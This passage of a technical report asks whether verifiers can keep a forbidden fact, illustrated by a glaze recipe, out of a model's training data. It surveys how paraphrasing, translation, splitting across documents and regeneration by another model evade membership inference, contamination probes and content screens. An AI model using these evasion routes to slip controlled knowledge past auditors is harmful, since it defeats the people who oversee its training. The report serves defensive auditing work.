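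The experiment measured detection, not how many facts Llama-2 had learned from the lyrical articles. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) also found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that such tests weaken sharply after paraphrasing, even though the model keeps the underlying knowledge. Together with Yang and colleagues' results, this suggests that rewriting can remove the trace a detector needs while leaving most of what a model can learn.

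### Querying with a similar rewriting

Li and colleagues reasoned that if a model was trained on ballads, an auditor should query it with ballads. The auditor doesn't know which style the company used, so the researchers' method searches for a style in two stages.

In the first stage, a helper model rewrites the opening sentences of some articles in each of 23 styles, such as sermon, interview, recipe or news report. The auditor picks the five styles whose openings the suspect model continues most confidently, tries them on the full texts and keeps the one that works best. In the second stage, the suspect model continues the first sentence of a rewritten text, and the helper model suggests how to change the rewriting instruction so that the rewrites resemble the continuation. The auditor keeps a change only if it improves detection. Finally, the helper rewrites both the suspected articles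 and a set of comparison texts, and the auditor runs an ordinary detector on the results.

The search only partly restores detection. On Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, the loss-based detector averaged an AUC of 63.7% across the 23 styles when the auditor queried with the originals, and 76.6% with the search, which means it ranked about three pairs in four correctly. The average gain was similar for styles outside the list, but gains varied considerably between styles, and the search gained nothing for one. The search can help without identifying the right style. For example, querying with lists of frequently asked questions improved detection of articles rewritten as news reports. One search took about eight hours and cost roughly $10 in GPT-4o fees.

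Because the method searches for the rewriting that most strongly suggests the model trained on a text, it might falsely implicate an innocent developer. Li and colleagues tested this with a model that had not trained on the articles in any form. For Wikipedia texts, the loss-based detector's AUC was 0.471 before the search and 0.465 after it, and the other detectors also stayed near 0.5. This is reassuring, although the test covered only one model and two collections of text.

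An average of 76.6% is better evidence about a whole collection than about a single document. If 100 suspected articles score that well against 100 others, the result is unlikely to be luck. But at a threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of unused texts, the improved detector catches about 11% of laundered texts. The second pottery firm is asking about one recipe, so this method would probably not settle its case.

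Two other conditions limit the result. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 100 texts, repeated 30 times, whereas a text typically appears only once in pretraining. Membership inference works poorly on pretraining data even without rewriting. The auditor also needs the original texts, along with comparison texts that were certainly not in the training data. A firm that knows which forum page to look for could have the originals, but a regulator looking for any text on a forbidden subject could not.

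The search is most useful when a developer keeps the training data secret or may have left files out of the log. A verifier who can read the whole log already has the apprentices' lesson and doesn't need to guess its style.

### How many restatements a model needs

One rewritten page among billions may have little effect on a model. How many restatements a model needs depends on whether it must only recite a fact or also use it.

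Allen-Zhu and Li found that when training text presents knowledge without enough variation, a model may memorize it yet be unable to answer any questions about it, even after instruction fine-tuning. Adding paraphrases, reordered sentences and translations during pretraining let models use the knowledge to answer questions. Varied rewriting that hides a text's source can therefore also make its content easier to learn.

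To measure how much knowledge a model can hold, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of the same series, presents each fact about invented people 1,000 times, and *Physics of Language Models* (2025) uses 100 repetitions. These counts are not minimum requirements, since the experiments were designed to measure storage under controlled conditions. A fact can also appear many times in the data, so 1,000 exposures do not require 1,000 passes. One pass through Wikipedia might include 1,000 mentions of the capital of the United States, while an obscure glaze might appear only once on the entire web.

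Models can retain a substantial amount from fewer exposures. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to match search queries with web addresses. After 16 exposures to each pair, a 0.6-billion-parameter model ranked the right address first for 67.4% of them. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 64.3% after two exposures, so larger models may need fewer repetitions. Spreading the exposures over different queries, but not repeating the same queries, improved results on queries the models had not seen.

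O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a leaked recipe in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*. They taught invented facts to existing models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, one fact at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models trained repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats. Others trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

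O'Neill and colleagues graded the answers twice. The lenient grade accepted an answer that stated the fact without properly answering the question, while the strict grade required the right conclusion, for example that a Zorvathine vessel would melt if it held liquid nitrogen. After repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points above strict ones, so the models could often state a fact they could not apply. After varied examples, the gap was only 3 or 4 points. More repetition did not consistently help the models apply a fact.

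Later training also erased much of what the models could do. After learning 20 facts in sequence, a model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts by the strict standard when taught with repeated statements, and 46% when taught with varied examples. Retention depended mainly on how the researchers taught the later facts, so a recipe's survival in a model may depend on the training that follows it.

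This kind of forgetting can leave information about a fact in the model. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, the original statement still kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. This is another reason a wrong answer about Harbour Blue is only weak evidence that a model lacks the recipe.

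A newer experiment suggests that a leaked recipe may need less variety than these results imply. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the same invented capitals, always written as plain statements. They then tested both copies in a list format that neither had seen in training. The copy that had first been trained on different capitals in five formats got 97.7% right. The other got 0.0%, and training it for four times as long did not help. Using currencies instead of capitals in the earlier training worked nearly as well, and even training on wrong answers helped considerably.

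A commercial model has normally seen millions of questions and answers before it reads about a particular glaze, so it may be able to retrieve the recipe from a plain statement repeated several times, without 24 different versions. Applying a fact seems harder. The models that O'Neill and colleagues used also had plenty of earlier training, but they still needed varied versions of a new fact before they could reason with it. Since Harbour Blue is a list of quantities, reciting it might be enough.

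None of these studies gives a number that a verifier could write into an agreement. About two dozen varied examples made an invented fact usable when the training concentrated on that fact, but restatements scattered through a pretraining run are diluted by the rest of the training data. They are also hard to count because, as *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out, other texts may contain enough information for a model to learn an answer or make an educated guess.

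### Why volume matters to a verifier

If a model needs many restatements, a verifier has many chances to find one. Suppose a content screen has a recall of r, meaning that it catches a share r of controlled items. If it judged n restatements independently, it would flag at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A screen that recognizes only 10% of rewritten recipes would flag at least one of 24 copies about 92% of the time. One flag could be enough, because an investigator could then search the log for similar texts. Extra copies help random inspection less. A verifier who reads 1% of the documents would find at least one of the 24 about 21% of the time.

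The formula overstates the chance of a flag because a screen's mistakes are not independent. If the screen fails to recognize proportions in verse, it will probably miss all 24 ballads, and the chance of a flag stays close to 10%. A screen that wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand will also produce a million false alarms in a log of a billion documents, and somebody has to check them.

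Repeating one file is easier to notice than restating it, because the same hash appears in the log in batch after batch. Developers repeat good material on purpose, so repetition alone proves nothing, but it gives the verifier a short list of files to read. Twenty-four restatements would not appear on that list, because each has a different hash.

A single leaked copy may teach a model little, but the standard step of rewriting every document in several versions can turn one forum page into many varied restatements, the kind of text models learn from best. Screening before this step allows only one opportunity to catch the page, but the page is still in its original wording. If logging begins after the rewriting, the log doesn't show that the resulting articles share a source.

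## Translation

Translation changes the wording of a text more thoroughly than paraphrase does, but a good translator tries to keep the meaning. In German, the Harbour Blue page would list "46 Teile Feldspat, 27 Teile Quarz, 18 Teile Kreide und 9 Teile Kaolin". The digits and the word "Kaolin" stay the same, but a program that looks for 13 matching words in a row would find no match. An Arabic version might share no characters with the English page, since many Arabic texts also use different digits, but anyone who reads Arabic could still mix the glaze from it.

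A translator could mistake "whiting", the chalk that potters use, for the fish of the same name and write "18 parts *Wittling*" in the German recipe. The numbers would still be right, and a potter would guess the correct ingredient.

### Arabic questions, English scores

Yang and colleagues had already found that translated test questions raise benchmark scores. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on English training questions plus Arabic translations of none, 10%, 50% or all of the test questions. They then gave each model the original English test. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

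| Model | No Arabic test questions (%) | 10% added (%) | 50% added (%) | All added (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.2 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 2.8 |

Every increase in Arabic material raised every model's English score. Adding translations also lengthened the training, which Abbas and colleagues did not control for, so longer training may explain some of the gain. Qwen's 2.8-point gain would be the easiest to explain this way. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing and finished barely above it.

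The results were mixed on XQuAD, a test in which the model finds answers in a passage it is given. A leaked question helps less on such a test because the answer is already in the passage. Llama and Gemma improved steadily, while Mistral's score fell from 0.302 to 0.114 with all the Arabic material.

Abbas and colleagues then tried two existing probes for leaked test questions, both in English. TS-Guessing shuffles the answer options, hides a wrong one and prompts the model to fill the gap. A model that gives the original position may have memorized the question's layout. Chance is 25%, and Llama scored 26%, 64% and 46% as the amount of Arabic material increased. The other models stayed near or below chance, except for Gemma, which scored 32% at the lowest level of Arabic material. The second probe, Min-K%++, checks whether a model predicts a text's tokens with unusual confidence. Its AUC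 on MMLU was between 0.33 and 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

The study doesn't describe training a model on leaked English questions, so it can't show that translation caused the probes to fail. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made that comparison earlier, in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*. They trained two models on three benchmarks, either in English or in one of seven other languages. One of their probes checks whether a model can recite a question's answer options. On MMLU, LLaMA3-8B's recitation accuracy was 10% before any leak, 73% after training on the English questions and at most 5% after training on any of the translations. This probe therefore detected the English leak but not the translated ones. Two other probes missed most of the leaks even in English.

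The scores of LLaMA3-8B on the English originals depended on the language of the leak and the kind of question:

| Benchmark | Before (%) | Leak in English (%) | Strongest translated leak (%) | Weakest translated leak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 98.0 | 80.6 (Spanish) | 65.3 (German) |
| MathQA (mathematics problems) | 42.0 | 97.8 | 95.1 (French) | 81.7 (Korean) |
| ARC Challenge (reasoning) | 60.8 | 91.6 | 79.9 (Italian) | 46.2 (Korean) |

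European languages generally had a stronger effect than Asian ones, which Yao and colleagues think may reflect shared pieces of vocabulary. They used LLaMA3-8B itself as the translator and suspect that poor translations caused the erratic ARC results. The mathematics problems carried over best. Harbour Blue is mostly numbers, so it may behave more like MathQA than ARC, though nobody has tested a recipe.

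### Comparing a model's answers across languages

Abbas and colleagues also propose a diagnostic. They ask the model each multiple-choice question in English, Arabic and French, with the options shuffled, and count how often all three answers agree. If a model guessed independently each time, the second and third answers would each match the first with probability 1/4, so all three would agree on (1/4)² = 6.25% of questions.

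Agreement was higher in every model trained on Arabic test questions than in the same model trained without them. Gemma's rose from 27% to 85% with all the Arabic material. Qwen's rose from 9% to 80% at the halfway level, then fell to 49%. Mistral had the largest gain in accuracy but the smallest change in agreement, from 24% to 31%.

Agreement across languages doesn't establish that a model trained on the questions, and Abbas and colleagues don't claim it does. A model that knows the subject well would give the same answer in all three languages without any leak. The agreement measure also includes matching wrong answers. Gemma gave matching answers on 85% of questions but answered only 28% correctly in the English test, so most of its matching answers must have been wrong. Recalling leaked answers can't explain that, although a habit of favouring one option might. The clearest evidence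 came from a comparison with an otherwise similar model trained without Arabic test questions, and an outside auditor would rarely have such a model.

Yao and colleagues built a different test, replacing each question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions. This should make the exam easier for a model that understands the material, because many of the new options are irrelevant, but it may confuse a model that has memorized every option as a correct answer. They report that the test exposes translated leaks. However, it requires a benchmark with known questions, which an agreement about glazes may not include.

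### Facts that stay in one language

Other experiments suggest that knowledge often fails to cross between languages. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, wrote questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, on the assumption that models had mostly met those facts in that language. One asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. Their transfer score is a conditional probability:

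transfer = P(correct in the target language | correct in the source language)

Four commercial models from 2025 scored between 61% and 67%, so even the best failed to transfer about a third of the facts it could state in the source language. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 17% and 40%. In one model family, transfer improved quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points.

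Facts transfer more easily between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every fact it knew in German to Indonesian, an unrelated language that also uses the Latin alphabet, but 23.5% of those it knew in Portuguese to Japanese. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five newer models and estimated that a shared script adds 12 to 13 percentage points to the chance of a correct answer. Once they accounted for script, belonging to the same language family made no significant difference. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) suggests that a shared script helps partly because facts transfer more easily when the names in them look alike in both languages, as "Paris" does in French and English.

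Some of these failures occur because the model doesn't recall something it knows. When Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the title of the source article in its original language, its transfer score rose from 62% to 76%. Bandarkar and colleagues supplied the original spelling of a question's key name, which raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched. A wrong answer in English is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks the recipe.

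Experiments that control the training data find much weaker transfer. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on equal amounts of two languages, and inserted texts about 2,048 invented facts. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted accuracy in English as a sum:

accuracy = a + b₁ × (exposures in English) + b₂ × (exposures in the other language)

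The ratio b₂/b₁ gives the value of a foreign exposure relative to a native one, and they averaged it over both directions. For English and Arabic it was 0.9% in a model of 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one of 7 billion. At 5.9%, a fact would need about 17 exposures in the other language to help as much as one native exposure. (The straight-line formula is an approximation, because later exposures help less than early ones.)

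Gaber and colleagues traced much of the problem to tokens. They trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the token numbers assigned to each word, and found essentially no transfer between them. When they replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent but kept the Arabic word order, the figure for the smaller model rose from 0.9% to 12.6%.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed every sentence mentioning the subjects of 500 facts. They then tested the model on those facts in Persian, with five plausible answers to choose from. It got 39.9% right among the facts it knew in English and 24.4% among those it did not, while a model with no Persian training got 26.0% overall. Accuracy was close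 to that 26.0% baseline for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English data, and 46% to 51% for those that appeared 100,000 to 10 million times. An obscure glaze would be among the rarer subjects.

Several differences could explain why leaked exam questions transferred between languages so much better than these facts. Abbas, Yao and their colleagues started with models that already knew several languages and trained them intensively on a small set of questions. The models then had to choose among a few options on subjects they partly understood. Gaber and colleagues' models had to learn both languages and connect unfamiliar names between them. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

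Weak transfer between languages gives a verifier little protection. If a model has learned the recipe from an Arabic page, a potter can ask for it in Arabic and have the answer translated. The developer has also broken the agreement, even if the model never answers an English question about the glaze.

### Screening every language

A verifier who reads the log therefore needs a content screen that works in every language the developer admits. Current filters can cover fewer languages. *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, filtered toxic text from its web data in nine languages, removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each. A fixed percentage works better for general cleaning than for enforcing a prohibition, because it removes the same share of documents whether a language contains thousands of forbidden ones or none.

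Accuracy also varies by language. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of safety screens for African languages, found that every family of models it tried scored highest in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a screen for unsafe prompts and answers, warns that a screen can do well in English and much worse in other languages if its training never covered them. It also reports having to prevent false alarms triggered by non-Latin script alone. With that error, a verifier would have to read many harmless pages, such as Arabic texts on pottery.

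*Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a toxicity classifier, trained only on English and Spanish, that reached an average AUC of 0.82 across 30 languages. For a verifier, the classifier's score on its weakest language matters more than the average, because the whole recipe could get through in a single poorly screened language.

The alternative is to translate everything into one language and screen the result. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared the two approaches for toxic text. Translating into English first beat the best available off-the-shelf classifier in 13 of 16 languages, but it won in only three of seven cases where the classifier had trained on the same kind of text in the same language. Translation helped more when its quality was higher and when the language had more web text, so it helped least where good classifiers are hardest to find. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and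 Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that translation errors are a particular problem in dialect and in text that mixes languages.

Translation models sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. Extra training for translation removed the refusals that human checkers examined, but it could reduce accuracy in languages with little data. If a model refuses to translate a document, the verifier should send the document to a person, because a screen that receives only a polite refusal may pass the document as harmless.

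These measurements concern abuse and unsafe requests, so they may not apply to technical knowledge. Toxicity depends on slurs and taboos that often have no direct equivalent in another language. A word like "feldspar" does have one, and quantities are easy to translate, so a screen for recipes might lose less in translation. It would still need testing on specialist words that translators get wrong, such as "whiting".

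A verifier can test the screen by giving it the same documents in two languages and counting how often it assigns the same label, as *MrGuard* (2025) does for prompts. This measures only consistency, and a screen that misses the recipe in both languages still counts as consistent. The verifier therefore also needs the screen's recall and false-positive rate in each language.

A verifier would also want the test documents to include both machine translations and text written directly in each language. A laundered page may well be a machine translation, while a recipe that an Egyptian potter posted would be in ordinary Arabic. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *BabelSafe* that most multilingual safety tests consist of machine translations, which can lose expressions specific to a language. They wrote theirs directly in each language. If a screen has not passed in some language,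 the developer can leave text in that language out of training until it does.

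## Splitting knowledge across harmless-looking documents

A screen that works in every language may still check documents one at a time. Suppose one post gives the amount of feldspar in Harbour Blue, another the silica, a third the cobalt and a fourth the firing temperature. A screen for complete glaze recipes would pass all four. This can happen without anyone intending it. Potters often answer each other's questions one figure at a time, and a developer who rewrites web pages as questions and answers may turn one recipe into four exchanges.

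The four posts still state every figure, so a reader only has to combine them. With hints, no document states the answer. For example, hundreds of potters might report that Harbour Blue is runnier than one familiar glaze and paler than another, and a model trained on all the reports might work out the proportions.

### Information that only the collection holds

Each of the four posts carries 4 of the recipe's 16 bits, so a strict enough screen could catch them individually. But documents can also reveal part of a recipe only when combined. For example, the 16 possible feldspar values, from 40 to 55 parts, can be arranged in a circle so that 40 follows 55. One page could place Harbour Blue 9 steps after a glaze called Grey Heron, and another could list Grey Heron at 53 parts. If Grey Heron's value was equally likely to be any of the 16, whatever Harbour Blue's was, neither page alone would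 reveal anything about Harbour Blue's value. A reader with both pages could count 9 steps on from 53 and get 46.

With S as the feldspar value and D₁ and D₂ as the two pages, the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(S; D₁, D₂) = I(S; D₁) + I(S; D₂ | D₁) = 0 + 4 bits

The second page carries 0 bits about the recipe by itself and 4 bits for a reader who already has the first. So proving that each document in a log carries no information about the recipe on its own doesn't prove that the whole log carries none. Denning's labels don't solve this problem either. The join of "open" and "open" is "open", so if both pages start with that label, anything computed from them is also labeled "open".

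### Inferring a city from distances

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) describes out-of-context reasoning as a model reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning, without that reasoning appearing in the context window (the text the model can draw on as it answers). The reasoning may happen inside the model while it computes the answer, or partly during training.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) studied an inductive form of knowledge splitting, in which a model infers a hidden fact from many training documents that each give only indirect evidence. They wanted to know whether a developer can keep a dangerous fact from a model by deleting every statement of it.

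In their best-known experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five hidden cities with labels such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorized. No document named the hidden city, and the test prompts contained none of the distances. The models gave the right name 56% of the time on average when asked which city a label stood for. They also assigned 57% probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

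There were five tasks in all:

| Task | Training documents | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city it is | Correct name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of a biased coin | The chance of heads | Low accuracy, but a detectable lean towards the right value |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of a function such as x + 14 | The function's definition | Correct for most simple functions, weaker on more complex ones |
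| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions, with no names | Which two functions | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% average probability on the correct value |

The coin tests show how little information a single hint can carry. In one test, the coin landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. If both are equally likely beforehand, one flip gives about 0.01 bits of information about which coin it is. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could identify the training coin from the probabilities given by the fine-tuned models for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

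To check that the models weren't just producing plausible answers, the researchers usually compared each result with the probability of the same answer to a question about a different hidden fact. They also tried in-context learning, putting up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Without written reasoning, the model did worse on all five tasks than after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. Increasing the number of documents from 10 to 200 made little or no difference. The comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning is generally better, because Treutlein and colleagues had chosen tasks to demonstrate learning from training data and had not tried to improve the prompts. But it suggests that the models worked out the hidden facts during training, since they largely failed to do so from documents in the prompt.

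The ability was unreliable, and results varied between runs and with the wording of questions, especially for the mixture of functions. The models were also weak at combining two functions they had learned, even after training on examples that combined others. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, but the two may differ in more than size. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake, because those cases would require much more complex reasoning. Both models are now old, so the results are better evidence that the effect exists than of how strong it is today.

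### Joining facts learned separately

Experiments that require a model to combine separate facts have given more negative results. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) taught a 13-billion-parameter model that one invented person was born in a certain year and that another was born in the same year. Asked for the second person's birth year, the model was right 5% of the time, no better than guessing among the 20 possible years. With both facts in the prompt, it was right every time. Across six such tasks, accuracy was between 85% and 100% with the facts in the prompt and close to chance when the model had learned them in training. Four other models of 7 to 13 billion parameters gave similar results.

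Training the model to write down the relevant facts before answering raised its accuracy to 93.5% when the question was whether two people shared a birth year, against 50% for guessing. But when the model first had to recall who was linked to whom, it never retrieved the right person. Hu and colleagues connect this to the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot say what B is. If a post says that Grey Heron has the same silica as Harbour Blue, a model asked about Harbour Blue may therefore fail to bring up Grey Heron.

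In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on "two-hop" questions. The models learned, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and then had to say where Russ's spouse was born. They recalled each fact almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the two-hop questions when they had to answer immediately. They did well when they could write out the steps.

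In further tests on Llama 3 8B, immediate answers beat chance when the two facts had appeared in the same training document. Hu and colleagues had found no such benefit from putting facts next to each other. The difference may come from the training data, since Balesni and colleagues put the facts in the order the question needed and included examples of two-hop questions with answers. Llama also answered about 20% of questions correctly when it had learned one fact in fine-tuning and already knew the other. For instance, it might learn in fine-tuning that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, and then name Scala's creator.

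Fine-tuning could be a poor imitation of ordinary pretraining. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. For some of these people, the pretraining data also included texts that combined two facts, such as the birthday of somebody's closest friend. The best mix of these texts raised accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people to 76%. For people whose facts had only appeared separately, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% with every mix. The largest model had 774 million parameters. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that naturally appear close together in long documents could have the same effect as the combined texts.

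The failure may also depend on how developers train. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues that fine-tuning stores a new fact as a word to output, while the second step of a multi-step question needs the fact in the form the model uses when reading about the thing that word names. A training method designed to store facts in that form raised accuracy on questions combining a new fact with a known one from about 30% to between 62% and 71% on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. This was higher than the models' accuracy on the same kind of question using only facts they already knew. These results come from a single-author preprint, but a verifier should hesitate to rely on a weakness that a different training method might remove.

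Larger models may also be better at combining facts. In a recent blog post, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that recent models can combine two or three facts without writing out any steps. Evans calls this post and others by Greenblatt a notable update on earlier work. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that failures vary between subjects and experimental settings. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues also found that performance changes with task complexity, even for relations as simple as "less than".

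### From behaviour back to a name

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation for an observation. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots' replies. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave each model a conversation in one chatbot's style and asked it to name the chatbot.

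GPT-4o gave the name Pangolin at least 84% of the time after being given at least one reply in German, up from 49% with no replies. It could not identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini could not identify any of the three. Imran and colleagues then trained GPT-4o in stages to use more words beginning with vowels. The version trained on the descriptions took four stages to reach 50% such words, while a version without them took seven. One success among three chatbots is weak evidence, and the researchers say that more behaviours and more realistic settings need testing.

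### Whether the results conflict

The experiments mostly tested different abilities. In the city experiment, placing City 50337 near Paris helped the model predict thousands of distances, so training directly rewarded finding the hidden fact. In contrast, a model can perfectly predict the training texts about Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace without connecting them. This difference in what training rewarded probably explains much of the difference in results, although no experiment has isolated its effect.

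Prior knowledge also matters. GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris was and what people eat there, so the question about food required it to combine a newly inferred fact with a familiar one. Balesni and colleagues also found that this kind of combination sometimes worked.

Out-of-context reasoning can produce errors too. Models that learn new facts sometimes generalize well and sometimes make things up. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use experiments on five language models to trace both outcomes to the same tendency to associate concepts, whether or not the concepts are related. A model trained on scattered remarks about glazes might therefore confidently give a wrong recipe.

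### From toy facts to long procedures

The negative results give a verifier little reassurance when a recipe has been split into pieces. A potter who wants Harbour Blue can ask the model for the feldspar, the silica, the cobalt and the temperature in turn and write down the answers, so the model never has to connect them. Even when one piece refers to another, the model can often work through the steps in writing. Splitting the recipe protects it only if the model failed to learn some pieces, or if nobody can tell which pieces belong together. For example, if the web contained three rival values for each of the four settings, the potter would have 81 combinations to test.

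Evidence from hints is harder to extend to procedures. Each hidden fact in Treutlein and colleagues' experiments was a single place, probability, function or set of values, while a procedure has many steps that must all work. Suppose a model infers each setting or step correctly 56% of the time, as it did the cities, and its errors are independent. It would get all four settings of Harbour Blue right about 10% of the time, and all the steps of a 20-step procedure about once in 100,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it would get all 20 steps right 36% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and a partly correct procedure can still save someone a lot of work. Still, a modest improvement on single facts could make a large difference to long procedures.

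The training data in these experiments was also unusually concentrated. A web crawl would scatter the hints among billions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues think this could make the inference harder, but that greater variety might help. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) offers some evidence from more ordinary text. For each of 15 points of grammar, the researchers set aside sentences that showed the rule directly, identified the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained models without those 60,000. Accuracy fell more than when they removed a matched random group. Models can evidently learn a rule of grammar partly from indirect evidence. However, grammar affects almost every sentence, while hints about an obscure glaze would be rare.

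But a hidden fact doesn't have to be famous. GPT-3.5 could learn functions with arbitrary constants, such as x + 883. In the same way, a model might learn that Harbour Blue has 46 parts of feldspar if enough documents depended on that number simply and consistently.

### The cost of screening combinations

To clear a collection by brute force, a verifier would have to screen every group of documents that might reveal something together. The number of groups of k documents in a log of n documents is

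C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)

If a screen could judge a million documents or groups per second, regardless of their length, it would take this long:

| Documents in the log | One at a time | Every pair | Every group of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 second | 6 days | 1.3 billion years |
| 1 billion | 17 minutes | 16,000 years | 1.3 × 10²¹ years |

Checking documents in groups of four would be enough to find the four posts about Harbour Blue. Hints as weak as the coin flips would require larger groups, and a log of a million documents contains about 10⁵²⁹ groups of 122. False alarms would also overwhelm the verifier. A billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so a screen that wrongly flagged one pair in a million would produce 500 billion false alarms.

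A sensible verifier would first narrow the search. If 200 documents mention Harbour Blue, a person or a model can read them together and check what they reveal. This should work well for documents that share a name or an unusual subject. It would fail if the documents used different names for the glaze, or if an important one, such as the one about Grey Heron, never mentioned it. The mixture-of-functions task had no names to search for, yet the models still learned something about the hidden functions.

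Reading the documents together may also fail to reveal what a model would learn from them. GPT-3.5 inferred less from 200 documents in its prompt than from training. Newer models would probably do better because they accept much longer prompts and can reason in writing. But Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that even leading reasoning models could not reliably use new patterns presented in a prompt. A screening program designed for a particular kind of hint could do better than these models. A few lines of code could locate City 50337 from its distances, but somebody would first have to suspect that the distances could identify a city.

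The verifier could also train a small model on the collection and prompt it for the recipe, which tests all the documents together without listing any combinations. If the small model gives the recipe, the verifier has found a problem. If it doesn't, a larger model still might, since GPT-4 inferred hidden facts that GPT-3.5 often missed, and GPT-4o identified a chatbot that GPT-4o mini could not.

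Even if a screen found every revealing combination, the two firms would still have to decide what to remove. Deleting either the page about Grey Heron or the page comparing it with Harbour Blue would protect the feldspar figure, but neither page is objectionable by itself. Some secrecy laws restrict compiling facts that may be published individually, but a rule for training data would also have to specify which harmless documents the developer must leave out.

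## Regenerating knowledge with another model

Paraphrasing, translating and splitting all start from a document that contains the recipe, but a language model that has already learned Harbour Blue can write the recipe out without one. Suppose a third company trained a model on a web crawl that included the forum page. The first pottery firm has never held a copy of that page, but it asks the company's model for a hundred lessons on blue glazes and trains its own model on them. The log begins with the lessons, and a verifier has no source document to match them against because the company's model composed them from what it had learned.

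The firm's request carries none of the recipe's 16 bits, since the firm would have typed the same words whichever recipe the potter had posted. The lessons can contain everything the company's model stores about Harbour Blue. By the data processing inequality, they cannot contain more, provided that the random numbers used to choose the model's words are also unrelated to the recipe. Baker and colleagues suggested that a prover hand over the program that generated its synthetic data. That program might be ten lines long and contain nothing about glazes, because the recipe is in the model it calls.

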